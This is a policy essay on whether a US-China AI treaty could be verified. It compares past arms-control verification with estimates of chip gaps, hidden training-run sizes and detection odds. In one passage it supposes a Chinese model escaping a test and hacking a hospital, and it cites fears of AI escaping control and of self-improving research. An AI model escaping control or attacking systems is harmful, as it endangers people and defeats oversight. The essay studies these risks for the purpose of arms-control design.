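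START I scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84, the INF Treaty at 53.74 and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran at 48.82. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Agreements about more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than the rest, with many exceptions. The researchers attribute the highest scores to "political symmetry", meaning that Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand thorough verification.

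If that is right, it is good news for an agreement between the United States and China. But the ranking depends on the weights, which Wan and colleagues chose. Suppose treaty A scores 80 on each of the four heavily weighted variables and 20 on the other two, while treaty B scores 60 on the four and 80 on the two. With the published weights for the four and, say, 0.5 for each of the others, A beats B by 72.5 to 62.5. With equal weights, B beats A by about 67 to 60. The light weight on independent inspectors probably helps treaties between two countries, which usually inspect each other. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this and provide a tool that lets readers change the weights.

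The Iran deal is a more serious problem for their explanation. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief, while the powers it negotiated with accepted no limits on theirs. The obligations were about as unequal as those in the NPT, yet the deal ranks fourth, and the researchers list it among the agreements that symmetry made possible. The top three agreements all involve the same two countries, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than three. Symmetry also isn't enough on its own, since the Biological Weapons Convention imposed equal duties on the superpowers too.

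A treaty can also score high without strict detection. START I ranks first because it had many kinds of inspection and gave inspectors a lot of access, but its verification was meant to catch militarily significant violations rather than every violation.

| Agreement | Uppsala score | Equal duties? | Meant to catch small violations? | Access to undeclared sites? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 | Yes | No | Only if the host agreed |
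| New START | 56.84 | Yes | No | No |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 | Yes | At the sites it covered | No |
| Iran deal | 48.82 | No | Yes | Yes, with a deadline for resolving disputes |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | Yes | No inspections | No |

Only the unequal agreement in the table meets both parts of the strict standard. That fits the sceptic's premise better than it fits the researchers' explanation. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has equal terms, would also meet both parts on paper if its members used the powers they have.

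Parties can also choose not to enforce a treaty's strict wording. START I, the treaty with the highest score, survived because neither government insisted on its strictest reading. It banned adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested what was essentially its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf think one could call this a militarily significant violation, since it let Russia deploy hundreds more warheads than it otherwise could have. The United States chose not to object, and the two sides agreed that Russia would mark the new launchers with paint and attach a red box to the missile's canister so that inspectors could tell the RS-24 from the Topol-M.

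### What the rivals could afford to give up

A sceptic could accept all these cases and still say that rivals allow demanding inspection only when little is at stake. The superpowers could give up one class of missile and their chemical weapons because they kept thousands of other nuclear warheads. Argentina and Brazil gave up a bomb that neither had built. No two rivals have accepted strict inspection of the weapons they relied on for survival. If frontier AI becomes as important as nuclear weapons, none of these precedents covers it.

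The best reply is that an AI agreement might satisfy both conditions. The United States and China would keep their nuclear weapons, so a country that cheated on AI would still face a rival able to destroy its cities. The agreement could also ban only systems more capable than any that exist now, so neither side would have to give up anything it already had. Both could keep the underlying technology too. Argentina and Brazil kept their nuclear technology, and Dunlap counts them among only six non-nuclear-weapon states that can enrich uranium.

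Each half of this reply has a weak point. Nuclear deterrence would offer less protection if a hidden AI system could help its owner find the other side's submarines or shoot down its missiles. The comparison with Argentina and Brazil assumes that each country can tell how far the other is from the banned weapon. Nuclear inspectors can count kilograms of enriched uranium, but AI developers are often surprised by what their own models can do. The comparison also fails once one country has trained a banned system, because the two would then face the same dispute over who goes first that helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

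## Whether the United States and China are peers, and what AI proposals ask of each

China's best AI models are months behind America's, and its chip industry is years behind. The sceptic's third premise, that the two countries are peers, could still be true. To be a peer, a country only has to be too strong to coerce and close enough behind that its rival cannot ignore it.

### The gap in models and chips

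Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies, make the strongest publicly available models. Chinese companies make the best models whose weights anyone can download, but these are some months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led downloadable models on one independent index in early December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

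These comparisons cover only released models. The leading American companies have stronger unreleased models, and outsiders do not know what models Chinese companies have not released.

The gap in chips is wider. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China's effort to build its own AI chips is "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending his government's chip policy, which gave him a reason to stress the lead. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) roughly measures the effect on computing power. The United States had about 75% of the total in its sample of large AI clusters and China had about 15%, but the sample covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity.

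How can a country be years behind in chips but only months behind in models? It can use more chips to make up for worse ones, buy or rent foreign ones, and copy methods that others have published. Fast progress also shortens the lag. Suppose a model's capability depends on "effective compute", meaning raw compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year in both countries, and the follower has 1/R as much as the leader, the follower reaches any given level later by

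ln R / ln g years

The table gives the lag for two illustrative growth rates.

| Leader's advantage in compute | Lag if effective compute grows tenfold a year | Lag if it grows threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 8 months | 18 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 25 months |
| 25 times | 17 months | 35 months |

A fivefold US advantage in compute, as in the 2025 sample, puts China eight months behind at the faster rate of progress. That is close to Epoch's estimate, but the match is partly luck, because the model assumes that both countries have equally good algorithms and that the compute ratio between them stays fixed. The model does show why a large advantage in chips can produce a fairly short lead. Even if the United States had 25 times as much compute, China would be less than a year and a half behind as long as progress continued at the faster rate.

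### Equal in capability or beyond coercion

Whether a country can be coerced depends on how it can retaliate, and a country well behind in a technology can still have many ways to do so. In 1963 the United States had about 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000, yet the United States could not make the Soviet Union accept seven inspections a year. West Germany was easier to pressure, despite its industrial strength, because it relied on American protection.

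China can resist American pressure in several ways. Its nuclear arsenal is far smaller than America's but still makes using force against it extremely dangerous. It has also shown that it can respond to economic pressure. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that after the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals that many high-tech products need. In September 2026 the White House was still working to restore shipments to levels it considered appropriate, and the two leaders extended their trade truce by two months. The need for a truce suggests that the United States cannot dictate terms to China.

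A peer must also be close enough that its rival needs its consent. Suppose Washington banned American companies from training systems above some dangerous level of capability, and Beijing did nothing. If China is eight months behind, it would reach that level about eight months after the Americans would have. The ban would delay the danger by about eight months, and China would take the lead. A longer delay would require either China's consent or a way to stop China.

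The American lead might be worth more than this if AI systems do a growing share of AI research, because whoever is ahead could then pull further ahead, and an eight-month advantage might become permanent. Scher and Thiergart's exception, in which tight export controls and well-guarded model weights make cooperation unnecessary for a while, also depends on the lead lasting. So China fairly clearly meets the first half of the definition of a peer, and it meets the second half as long as the American lead neither compounds nor widens much. The sceptic's third premise looks right as of late 2026 but could become false within a few years.

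American policy is unsettled on whether China is a peer in AI. Officials and researchers have variously proposed making China a partner in policing other countries, keeping the technology from it, and holding it as an equal to the same strict limits as the United States.

### China as joint guardian

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is the best-known plan for a partnership against others. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Its nonproliferation measures target terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips to detect smuggling, companies would protect the weights of their most capable models from theft, and developers would build in safeguards against misuse. The United States and China could both want this, because a terrorist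 who used AI to design a pathogen would threaten both.

Nonproliferation is only one part of that strategy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want the United States to compete with China in chips and military AI, and they expect each country to hold back from a bid for dominance because the other threatens to sabotage its AI projects. The United States would treat China as both a partner in nonproliferation and a target of deterrence, much as it treated the Soviet Union in the 1960s.

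*International Governance of Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager, discusses a related arrangement, "NPT+", which combines rules against the spread of a technology with norms for how the countries that have it may use it. This would answer part of the non-nuclear states' complaint about the NPT. But norms of use are hard to check. If the United States and China promised not to let AI systems choose military targets, for example, each would have to rely on the other's account of what happened inside its command centres.

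The two governments discussed AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Press reports mentioned a protocol to keep advanced AI away from non-state actors, which would have been a modest step towards joint guardianship. However, the two sides signed nothing on AI guardrails, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

Companies in both countries publish their model weights, which is a serious obstacle to this kind of deal. Once weights are published, anyone with enough chips can run the model, and nobody can take it back. The NPT forbids the nuclear equivalent. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. The Next Web had reported in October that the model scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 33% for its predecessor, even though Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training. An agreement to keep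 such abilities from criminals would have to restrict these releases, and that would hurt China more than the United States because anyone can download China's best models.

The two governments would also have to agree on who the dangerous outsiders are. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that Beijing sees AI partly as a risk to the security of the regime and the Communist Party. Both governments would presumably consider a terrorist with a bioweapon a threat. Beijing might consider dissidents who use AI to evade censorship a threat too, but Washington would not want to help stop them.

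### China as the party denied

Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to try to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. In November 2026, the best chip that Chinese companies could buy with a licence was still Nvidia's H200, which AsiaOne describes as the second tier of the company's range. Bessent said that few Chinese orders had come in because China was trying to build its own chips.

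The controls had a gap because they covered the movement of chips but not their use. A Chinese company could, for example, rent time on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, send its data over the internet and receive the trained weights the same way, without the chips ever entering China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule also applies to businesses in third countries, because many of these data centres are there.

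The rule could hurt Moonshot, which expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in November. Moonshot has some reason to exaggerate the damage in the hope of getting the rule relaxed, but also some reason to play it down for investors.

Chip controls, sometimes described as nonproliferation, aim to stop a rival from acquiring something dangerous, but they are closer to the Nuclear Suppliers Group than to the NPT. The NPT's non-nuclear members agreed to their restrictions and got something in return. China has not agreed to the chip controls and gets nothing for them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a club of exporters that formed after India's 1974 test to coordinate what its members would sell, which they can do without the buyer's permission. The proposed Secure Chips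 Agreement is similar, since it would also treat China as a country to keep away from advanced chips.

Denying China chips lets Washington act without waiting for Beijing, but it could make a later treaty harder to verify and negotiate. The United States can count chips most easily while a few firms outside China make nearly all of them. If denial pushes China into making its own in large numbers, Washington will know less about how many China has. Counting chips, the method inspectors would most want to use, would then be less effective, and Washington could no longer bargain with access to chips.

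Denial also makes guardianship harder, because guardianship needs the two powers to work together as the superpowers did over the NPT. China has little reason to help Washington keep chips from others while Washington is also withholding them from China. The remote-access rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen for talks that included AI safety.

### China as an equal under strict limits

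Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction, have drafted a treaty that would put the same limits on everyone. This is the draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. All of its members, including those two, would accept limits on the size of training runs:

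| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | Allowed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed if the developer declares it and accepts monitoring |
| Above 10^24 operations, or above 10^23 for further training of an existing model | Banned |

The draft would also put every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared, monitored facilities. That limit is low enough that someone with an unmonitored group of chips would have to run them for years to reach the ban. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get about 40% of that in practice. Sixteen of them would therefore need about 18 days to reach the declaration threshold of 10^22 operations and about five years to reach the ban at 10^24.

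The draft's training limit of 10^24 operations is low. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 20 times as many, 2 × 10^25, to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Under the draft, both countries could keep using the models they have, but neither could train another one on the scale of GPT-4.

Equal limits would burden the two countries differently. American companies have more chips, so they would have more of them standing idle or switched to running old models. China would have to stop while it was behind. In the formula above, halting progress in both countries preserves the leader's advantage, so the follower cannot catch up. Beijing might well see a freeze as a way to make American superiority permanent.

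Beijing might accept anyway, for two reasons. First, a government will sometimes give up more than its rival under the same rule, as the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty. Second, if the American lead could compound, a country eight months behind has more to fear from the race than from a freeze. A freeze would end its chance to catch up but also remove the risk of falling hopelessly behind. Washington would face the opposite choice, and would want the treaty less as Americans became more confident that they were about to win.

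Third countries would formally get better terms than the NPT gave non-nuclear states, because the two leading powers would live under the same rules. But they would have less freedom to stay outside the agreement, because members would refuse to supply chips to countries that did not join, could impose sanctions on them, and could, as a last resort, take action against a project that threatened to produce superintelligence. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to sign such an agreement.

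### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Talks between Washington and Beijing have been much less ambitious than any of these plans. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying the two sides held their first AI dialogue during September's trade consultations in the United States. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that month and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

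Trump lowered expectations just before his summit with Xi at the White House, saying that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). On 26 September the two governments announced a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

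The American and Chinese statements, quoted side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely. They differ most clearly in what they call the technology. The White House calls it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said the two sides had agreed to use that name, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese statement uses "AI" throughout. The difference is small, but it shows how easily two governments can describe the same agreement differently when they have not signed a common text.

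Berkowitz also points out that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough to report through the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Suppose a Chinese model escaped from a test and broke into an American hospital's computers. The Chinese government might report it at once, report it after an investigation, or leave the matter to the company. None of these choices would breach anything the two governments have published.

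Lonergan concludes that the September measures are confidence-building measures, not arms control. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that rivals take to make accidents and misunderstandings less likely. The September measures do not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and they include no enforcement or verification. The hotline set up between Washington and Moscow in 1963 was also a confidence-building measure, and it was useful even though it did not limit weapons.

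The White House said the next exchange would happen by November. On 10 November Bessent said Trump's coming meeting with Xi would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to share how they test advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and talked about AI.

The two accounts of that meeting differ on substance. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, mentions no agreement on military AI. In it, Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control.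 The leaders may have agreed on more than the Chinese side published, or Bessent may have described a shared view as a pledge.

If the pledge is real, it goes further than the one Xi made with President Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new pledge still only covers how AI is used and does not cap models, chips or training. Neither government has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

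It is unclear whether the separate exchange planned for November took place. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible department, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Neither government appears to have announced any session apart from the leaders' own conversation by early December. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

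### Chinese views of unequal rules

China officially holds that AI rules should be the same for everyone and made mainly through the United Nations. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the government argued that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposed exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that hold other countries back.

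Chinese spokespeople applied this position to both of the unequal roles in the autumn of 2026. In November, Mao Ning rejected the role of the party denied access when a reporter asked her about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. She replied that AI belongs to all humanity, and that nobody should draw ideological lines in the field or form closed, exclusive circles, as 曾 (2026) reports in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*.

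China is also wary of appearing to form a two-power club with the United States. In September a reporter suggested to another spokesman, Guo Jiakun, that the new dialogue followed an American model, and asked whether China's stance had changed. Guo answered that the UN should remain the main channel and that the world needs a "fair and equitable" system, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). He added that China was willing to keep talking to the United States. Beijing would find a joint guardianship awkward to defend to the developing countries whose support it wants, because it would be helping to keep them from a technology that it says everyone has a right to.

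China objects to discriminatory regimes in principle, but it might still defend an AI regime that discriminated in its favour, just as it eventually accepted a privileged place in the NPT. It would be more likely to do so if it could present the arrangement as a safety measure rather than a way to exclude other countries.

Trump, by contrast, said at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed worldwide regulation that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China has therefore not had to give anything up so far by supporting equal rules through the UN, because there has been no prospect of Washington agreeing to them. China has also not said publicly whether "equal" would include foreign inspectors in its data centres.

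Some Chinese experts have gone further than their government. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, leading Chinese computer scientists, including Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, joined Western colleagues in proposing "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The red lines would apply to every developer in every country. The scientists were not speaking for the Chinese government, but such prominent people would probably not have signed something it strongly opposed.

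Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees value in the modest steps of 2026. ABC News reports that he told the Associated Press the emphasis on working-level talks and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability between the countries "more durable and institutionalized". On this view, officials need to get used to working together before they can negotiate anything harder. Argentina and Brazil built confidence in a similar order, although it took them more than a decade.

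### Would equal rules bind only Washington?

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that has long been critical of arms control, argues that equal AI rules would in practice bind only the United States. One plausible reason is that employees of an American company that broke a treaty could go to a journalist, a member of Congress or a court, while an employee of a Chinese company that broke it on government orders would have almost nowhere safe to object. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme is a precedent.

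That precedent is evidence against equal rules without inspectors, since the same government destroyed its missiles under the INF Treaty, which provided for inspectors. The think tank's argument applies to the promises of September and November 2026, which nobody can check, but they require so little that Washington would lose almost nothing if it alone kept them. The argument applies much less to a treaty that could detect Chinese cheating. It also doesn't support unequal rules, because China could cheat at least as easily on a treaty it resented.

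China also has reasons to doubt the United States. The United States has secret programmes of its own, and it left the ABM Treaty lawfully when it no longer wanted the limits. Chinese officials may fear that an American president would sign an agreement, collect information about Chinese data centres, and then withdraw.

Still, the two countries do differ in openness, which affects how thorough inspections must be. Suppose each side wants a 90% chance of catching a hidden run in the other country. If leaks and journalism would expose 60% of hidden American runs and 20% of Chinese ones, and inspections work independently of these, inspectors would have to catch 75% of hidden runs in the United States and 87.5% in China. China would therefore need more thorough inspections, even though both countries would have the same duties and detection goal. Beijing would probably call that discrimination.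 The simplest remedy would be for Washington to accept equally thorough inspections, as it did with the Utah rocket plant under the INF Treaty.

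## How large a hidden AI violation must be to matter

Eight kilograms of stolen plutonium can give a country its first bomb, but the superpowers could each have hidden dozens of warheads without changing much. The sceptic's first premise is that AI is like the first case, in that a small hidden violation could be decisive, so inspectors must be able to catch it. Whether this is true depends partly on the technology and partly on what the agreement allows the honest party to do while the other cheats.

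### How a small lead could become decisive

The main argument for the premise is that AI could take over AI research. A country a few months ahead would then have better AI systems doing its research, so it would build the next systems sooner and its lead would grow. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. On this view, a hidden project would only need to automate AI research before its rival did.

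In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which has some of the best data on how much AI is used to build AI. Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company adopted in May 2026. The typical engineer there was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark think this overstates the gain in productivity.

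Anthropic also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 its best model averaged a threefold speedup. By April 2026 a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, achieved a speedup of about 52-fold. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

In another experiment, Anthropic had a team of AI agents study how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, which is an open research problem. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

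Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models to suggest a next step. Another model, which could see how the work turned out, rated the suggestion of Anthropic's best model above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. This sample favored the models because it included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

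This remaining human work limits how fast research can go. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If AI does 90% of the work 50 times faster, research goes about 8.5 times faster. Even if AI did that 90% instantly, research could go only ten times faster, because people would still do the other tenth at the old speed. A runaway lead therefore probably requires AI to do nearly everything. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Clark gives a better than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. He has a commercial reason to talk up the technology, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public (Nolan, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, 2026). But the test results are specific, and they all moved in the same direction within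 a year.

### The case that advantage is gradual

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI's strategic value is continuous, while that of nuclear weapons is binary because even the oldest and crudest atomic bomb transforms a country's position. They compare AI to the combustion engine and electricity, where having the technology matters less than how well it performs. If they are right, a slightly better hidden model would give its owner only a slight advantage. They accept that superintelligence might change this by giving its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, but they call superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven concept.

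American companies have increasingly used AI in their own research, but so far this has not made their seven-month lead over Chinese companies permanent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, estimates that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause.

A lead of the same length may matter more than it used to, though. According to Anthropic, the length of the tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, rather than every seven months as before. At that rate, a country with a seven-month lead could handle tasks more than three times as long as its rival could, up from twice as long on the earlier trend. That is a considerable commercial advantage, but it's hard to see how it would let one nuclear power dictate to another.

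In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that much better AI would let a country escape nuclear retaliation. He argues that the country would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or build an almost perfect defence. For the strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores at the same time, through thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse together. If a strike required 1,000 independent steps to work, each with a 99.9% chance, it would succeed only 37% of the time. Even a perfect missile defence would not be enough, because the rival could smuggle bombs in.

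Fearon's argument answers the worry that a hidden AI could neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent. He acknowledges that it would fail if AI could control the minds of enemy leaders, but he thinks nuclear weapons would then be far from anyone's biggest problem. He says little to reassure a government that fears something short of invasion. North Korea's bombs protect it from conquest, but they have not made it rich or influential. China or the United States could keep its nuclear deterrent and still lose a great deal to a rival with far better AI.

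Some violations would also matter even if they gave nobody an advantage. MIRI's researchers mainly fear an AI system that escapes everyone's control. If a hidden project built one, the violator would suffer too, and nuclear deterrence would not stop the AI. Under a treaty meant to prevent this, a violation is significant if it is large enough to cause such a loss of control.

### Why a pause changes the argument

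The historical evidence on leads comes from a race in which all sides kept developing AI. The follower caught up because it kept training new models and copying what the leader had published. In a pause, the honest party stops, so a hidden project can slowly build up a lead even with fewer chips and worse researchers. Anthropic says that in any pause, whoever continues in secret "could inherit the lead".

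So Horowitz and Kahn could be right about ordinary competition even if the sceptic is right about a strict treaty. Even if progress is gradual and each secret step is small, nothing under such a treaty reduces the violator's gains until somebody discovers them. Whether a violation matters then depends on how far the violator can get before discovery and how quickly the honest party can catch up.

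### What would count as a significant quantity

The IAEA can set one significant quantity for plutonium because physics determines roughly how much a bomb needs. The equivalent for AI would be the approximate amount of compute at which nobody could rule out that a developer could build a decisive or uncontrollable system. That amount is much more uncertain. MIRI's researchers admit that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, and say that is why they set their limit low.

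Consider a hidden data centre with 1,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about what developers get from an Nvidia H100. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

1,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

If a frontier training run takes 10^27 operations, the hidden run uses 0.3% as many. It would be three times the MIRI draft's limit for training a new model and about 30 times its limit for further training of an existing one.

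| Limit in the agreement | Size of the 1,000-chip run | Chips needed to reach the limit in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations (a frontier run) | 0.3% of the limit | About 320,000 |
| 10^24 operations (MIRI's limit for new models) | 3 times the limit | About 320 |
| 10^23 operations (MIRI's limit for further training) | 31 times the limit | About 32 |

A thousand chips is a small number compared with how many have been smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The example would need about one in every 660 of those. All 660,000, if gathered in one place, could complete a frontier run of 10^27 operations in about six weeks. These smugglers were evading export controls rather than treaty inspectors, and their chips are probably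 scattered among many buyers. Still, judging by these figures, a limit that takes 320 chips to break would probably be much harder to police than one that takes 320,000.

A hidden training run can break the limit without being dangerous, however. MIRI's researchers estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. A hidden run of 3 × 10^24 operations that started from scratch and used similar methods would produce a model no better than R1, and both countries would still have far stronger models from before the treaty. Like the Krasnoyarsk radar, the run would be a clear violation with little strategic value.

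Further training is more worrying because a violator could start from a frontier model it already has and spend the same 3 × 10^24 operations making it better at, say, hacking or AI research. MIRI's lower limit for further training reflects this danger, but the 16 H100s that the draft allows outside monitored sites could reach even that limit in about six months.

A violator may not need a large run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic improvements behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those improvements with less than eight H100s' worth of computing, or around 10^21 operations. The MIRI draft requires developers to declare a run only at ten times that amount, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. Any significant quantity that inspectors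 could enforce would therefore leave some important research below it.

### How long it takes to turn chips into an advantage

The IAEA's deadlines reflect how long a state would need to turn its material into bomb parts. For AI, this conversion time depends on what the violator wants.

Hacking would probably be the quickest use of a secretly trained model. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks of the company putting it to work. A government that had secretly trained a better hacking model could start using it almost at once, without building anything. New weapons would take much longer. Fearon points out that even a brilliant AI design for drone swarms needs factories, production methods and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. An army also has to learn to use the swarms.

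The closest thing to an estimate for a decisive advantage comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China put almost all their AI chips under joint monitoring. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who helped write parts of the scenario, says about 1.5% of existing chips might stay hidden. It reports the forecasters' calculation that a country using those chips for the most dangerous military AI it could build would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if there is no deal.

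Why would the hidden project be so slow? It has very few chips, and the forecasters think that chips largely determine the speed of research. A simple model shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose an open race would take D years to get from the treaty's ceiling to a decisive system. A hidden project has a share c of the open race's compute, and its research moves at c^a times the speed of the race, where a measures how strongly research depends on compute. The hidden project then takes

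D / c^a years

The table gives the results if the open race would take one year.

| How research speed depends on compute | Hidden project with 1.5% of the compute | Hidden project with 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion (a = 1) | 67 years | 333 years |
| A quarter of the compute gives half the speed (a = 0.5) | 8 years | 18 years |
| A sixteenth of the compute gives half the speed (a = 0.25) | 3 years | 4 years |

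The middle row is close to the forecasters' answer, but the other two rows differ so widely that "a decade" deserves little weight unless we know which row is nearest the truth. Scher writes that it is not publicly established how far compute holds back frontier research. The improvements that needed only eight chips point towards the bottom row. But he also cites evidence that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and that some of the most valuable improvements show their full benefit only at scale. This evidence points towards the top row.

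Automated research may also increase how large a hidden violation must be to matter. Once AI systems do the research, they need chips to run, so a project short of chips is also short of researchers. Favaro and Clark expect that if AI development became fully automated, compute and gains in efficiency would set its pace. This partly weakens the sceptic's argument, because the technology that might make a small lead decisive also makes a small hidden project slower than an open one, though still faster than a rival that had stopped.

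The model leaves out two things that would help the violator. A hidden project would speed up as its own AI improved, and it could copy any advances others published. The discovery of a far more efficient way to train AI could also make the calculation worthless.

Conversion time determines how good inspectors have to be. Suppose the honest party would need a year to catch up after finding the hidden project, since it could return to the pace of the open race. If the violator needs eight years to build a decisive system, inspectors have about seven to find the project. A 28% chance of detection each year would give them a 90% chance overall. If the violator needs only three years, inspectors have about two, and would need a 68% chance each year to reach the same 90%. The honest party might catch up faster with a crash programme of its own. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan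 Project” get?*, estimated that a national project could bring the growth of training compute forward by two years. But if inspectors found the project after the violator had a decisive system, it would be too late, however many chips the honest party had.

### Better algorithms shrink the threshold

A fixed AI threshold becomes less reliable as developers learn to do more with less compute, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be about as useful to a bomb-maker in 2036 as it is today.

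GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 give a rough idea of how fast the training compute needed for a given level of ability is falling. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after using about 2 × 10^25 operations to train it. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, came out 22 months later and took about a fifth as many. At that rate, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The true rate could be higher, because R1 was better than GPT-4. It could also be lower, because R1 gets some of its ability by running for longer on each question, which shifts some of the computing from training to use.

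Suppose the rate is threefold a year and some dangerous ability takes 10^27 operations today. The table shows what a hidden project would need later.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 320,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 36,000 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4,000 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 440 |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 49 |

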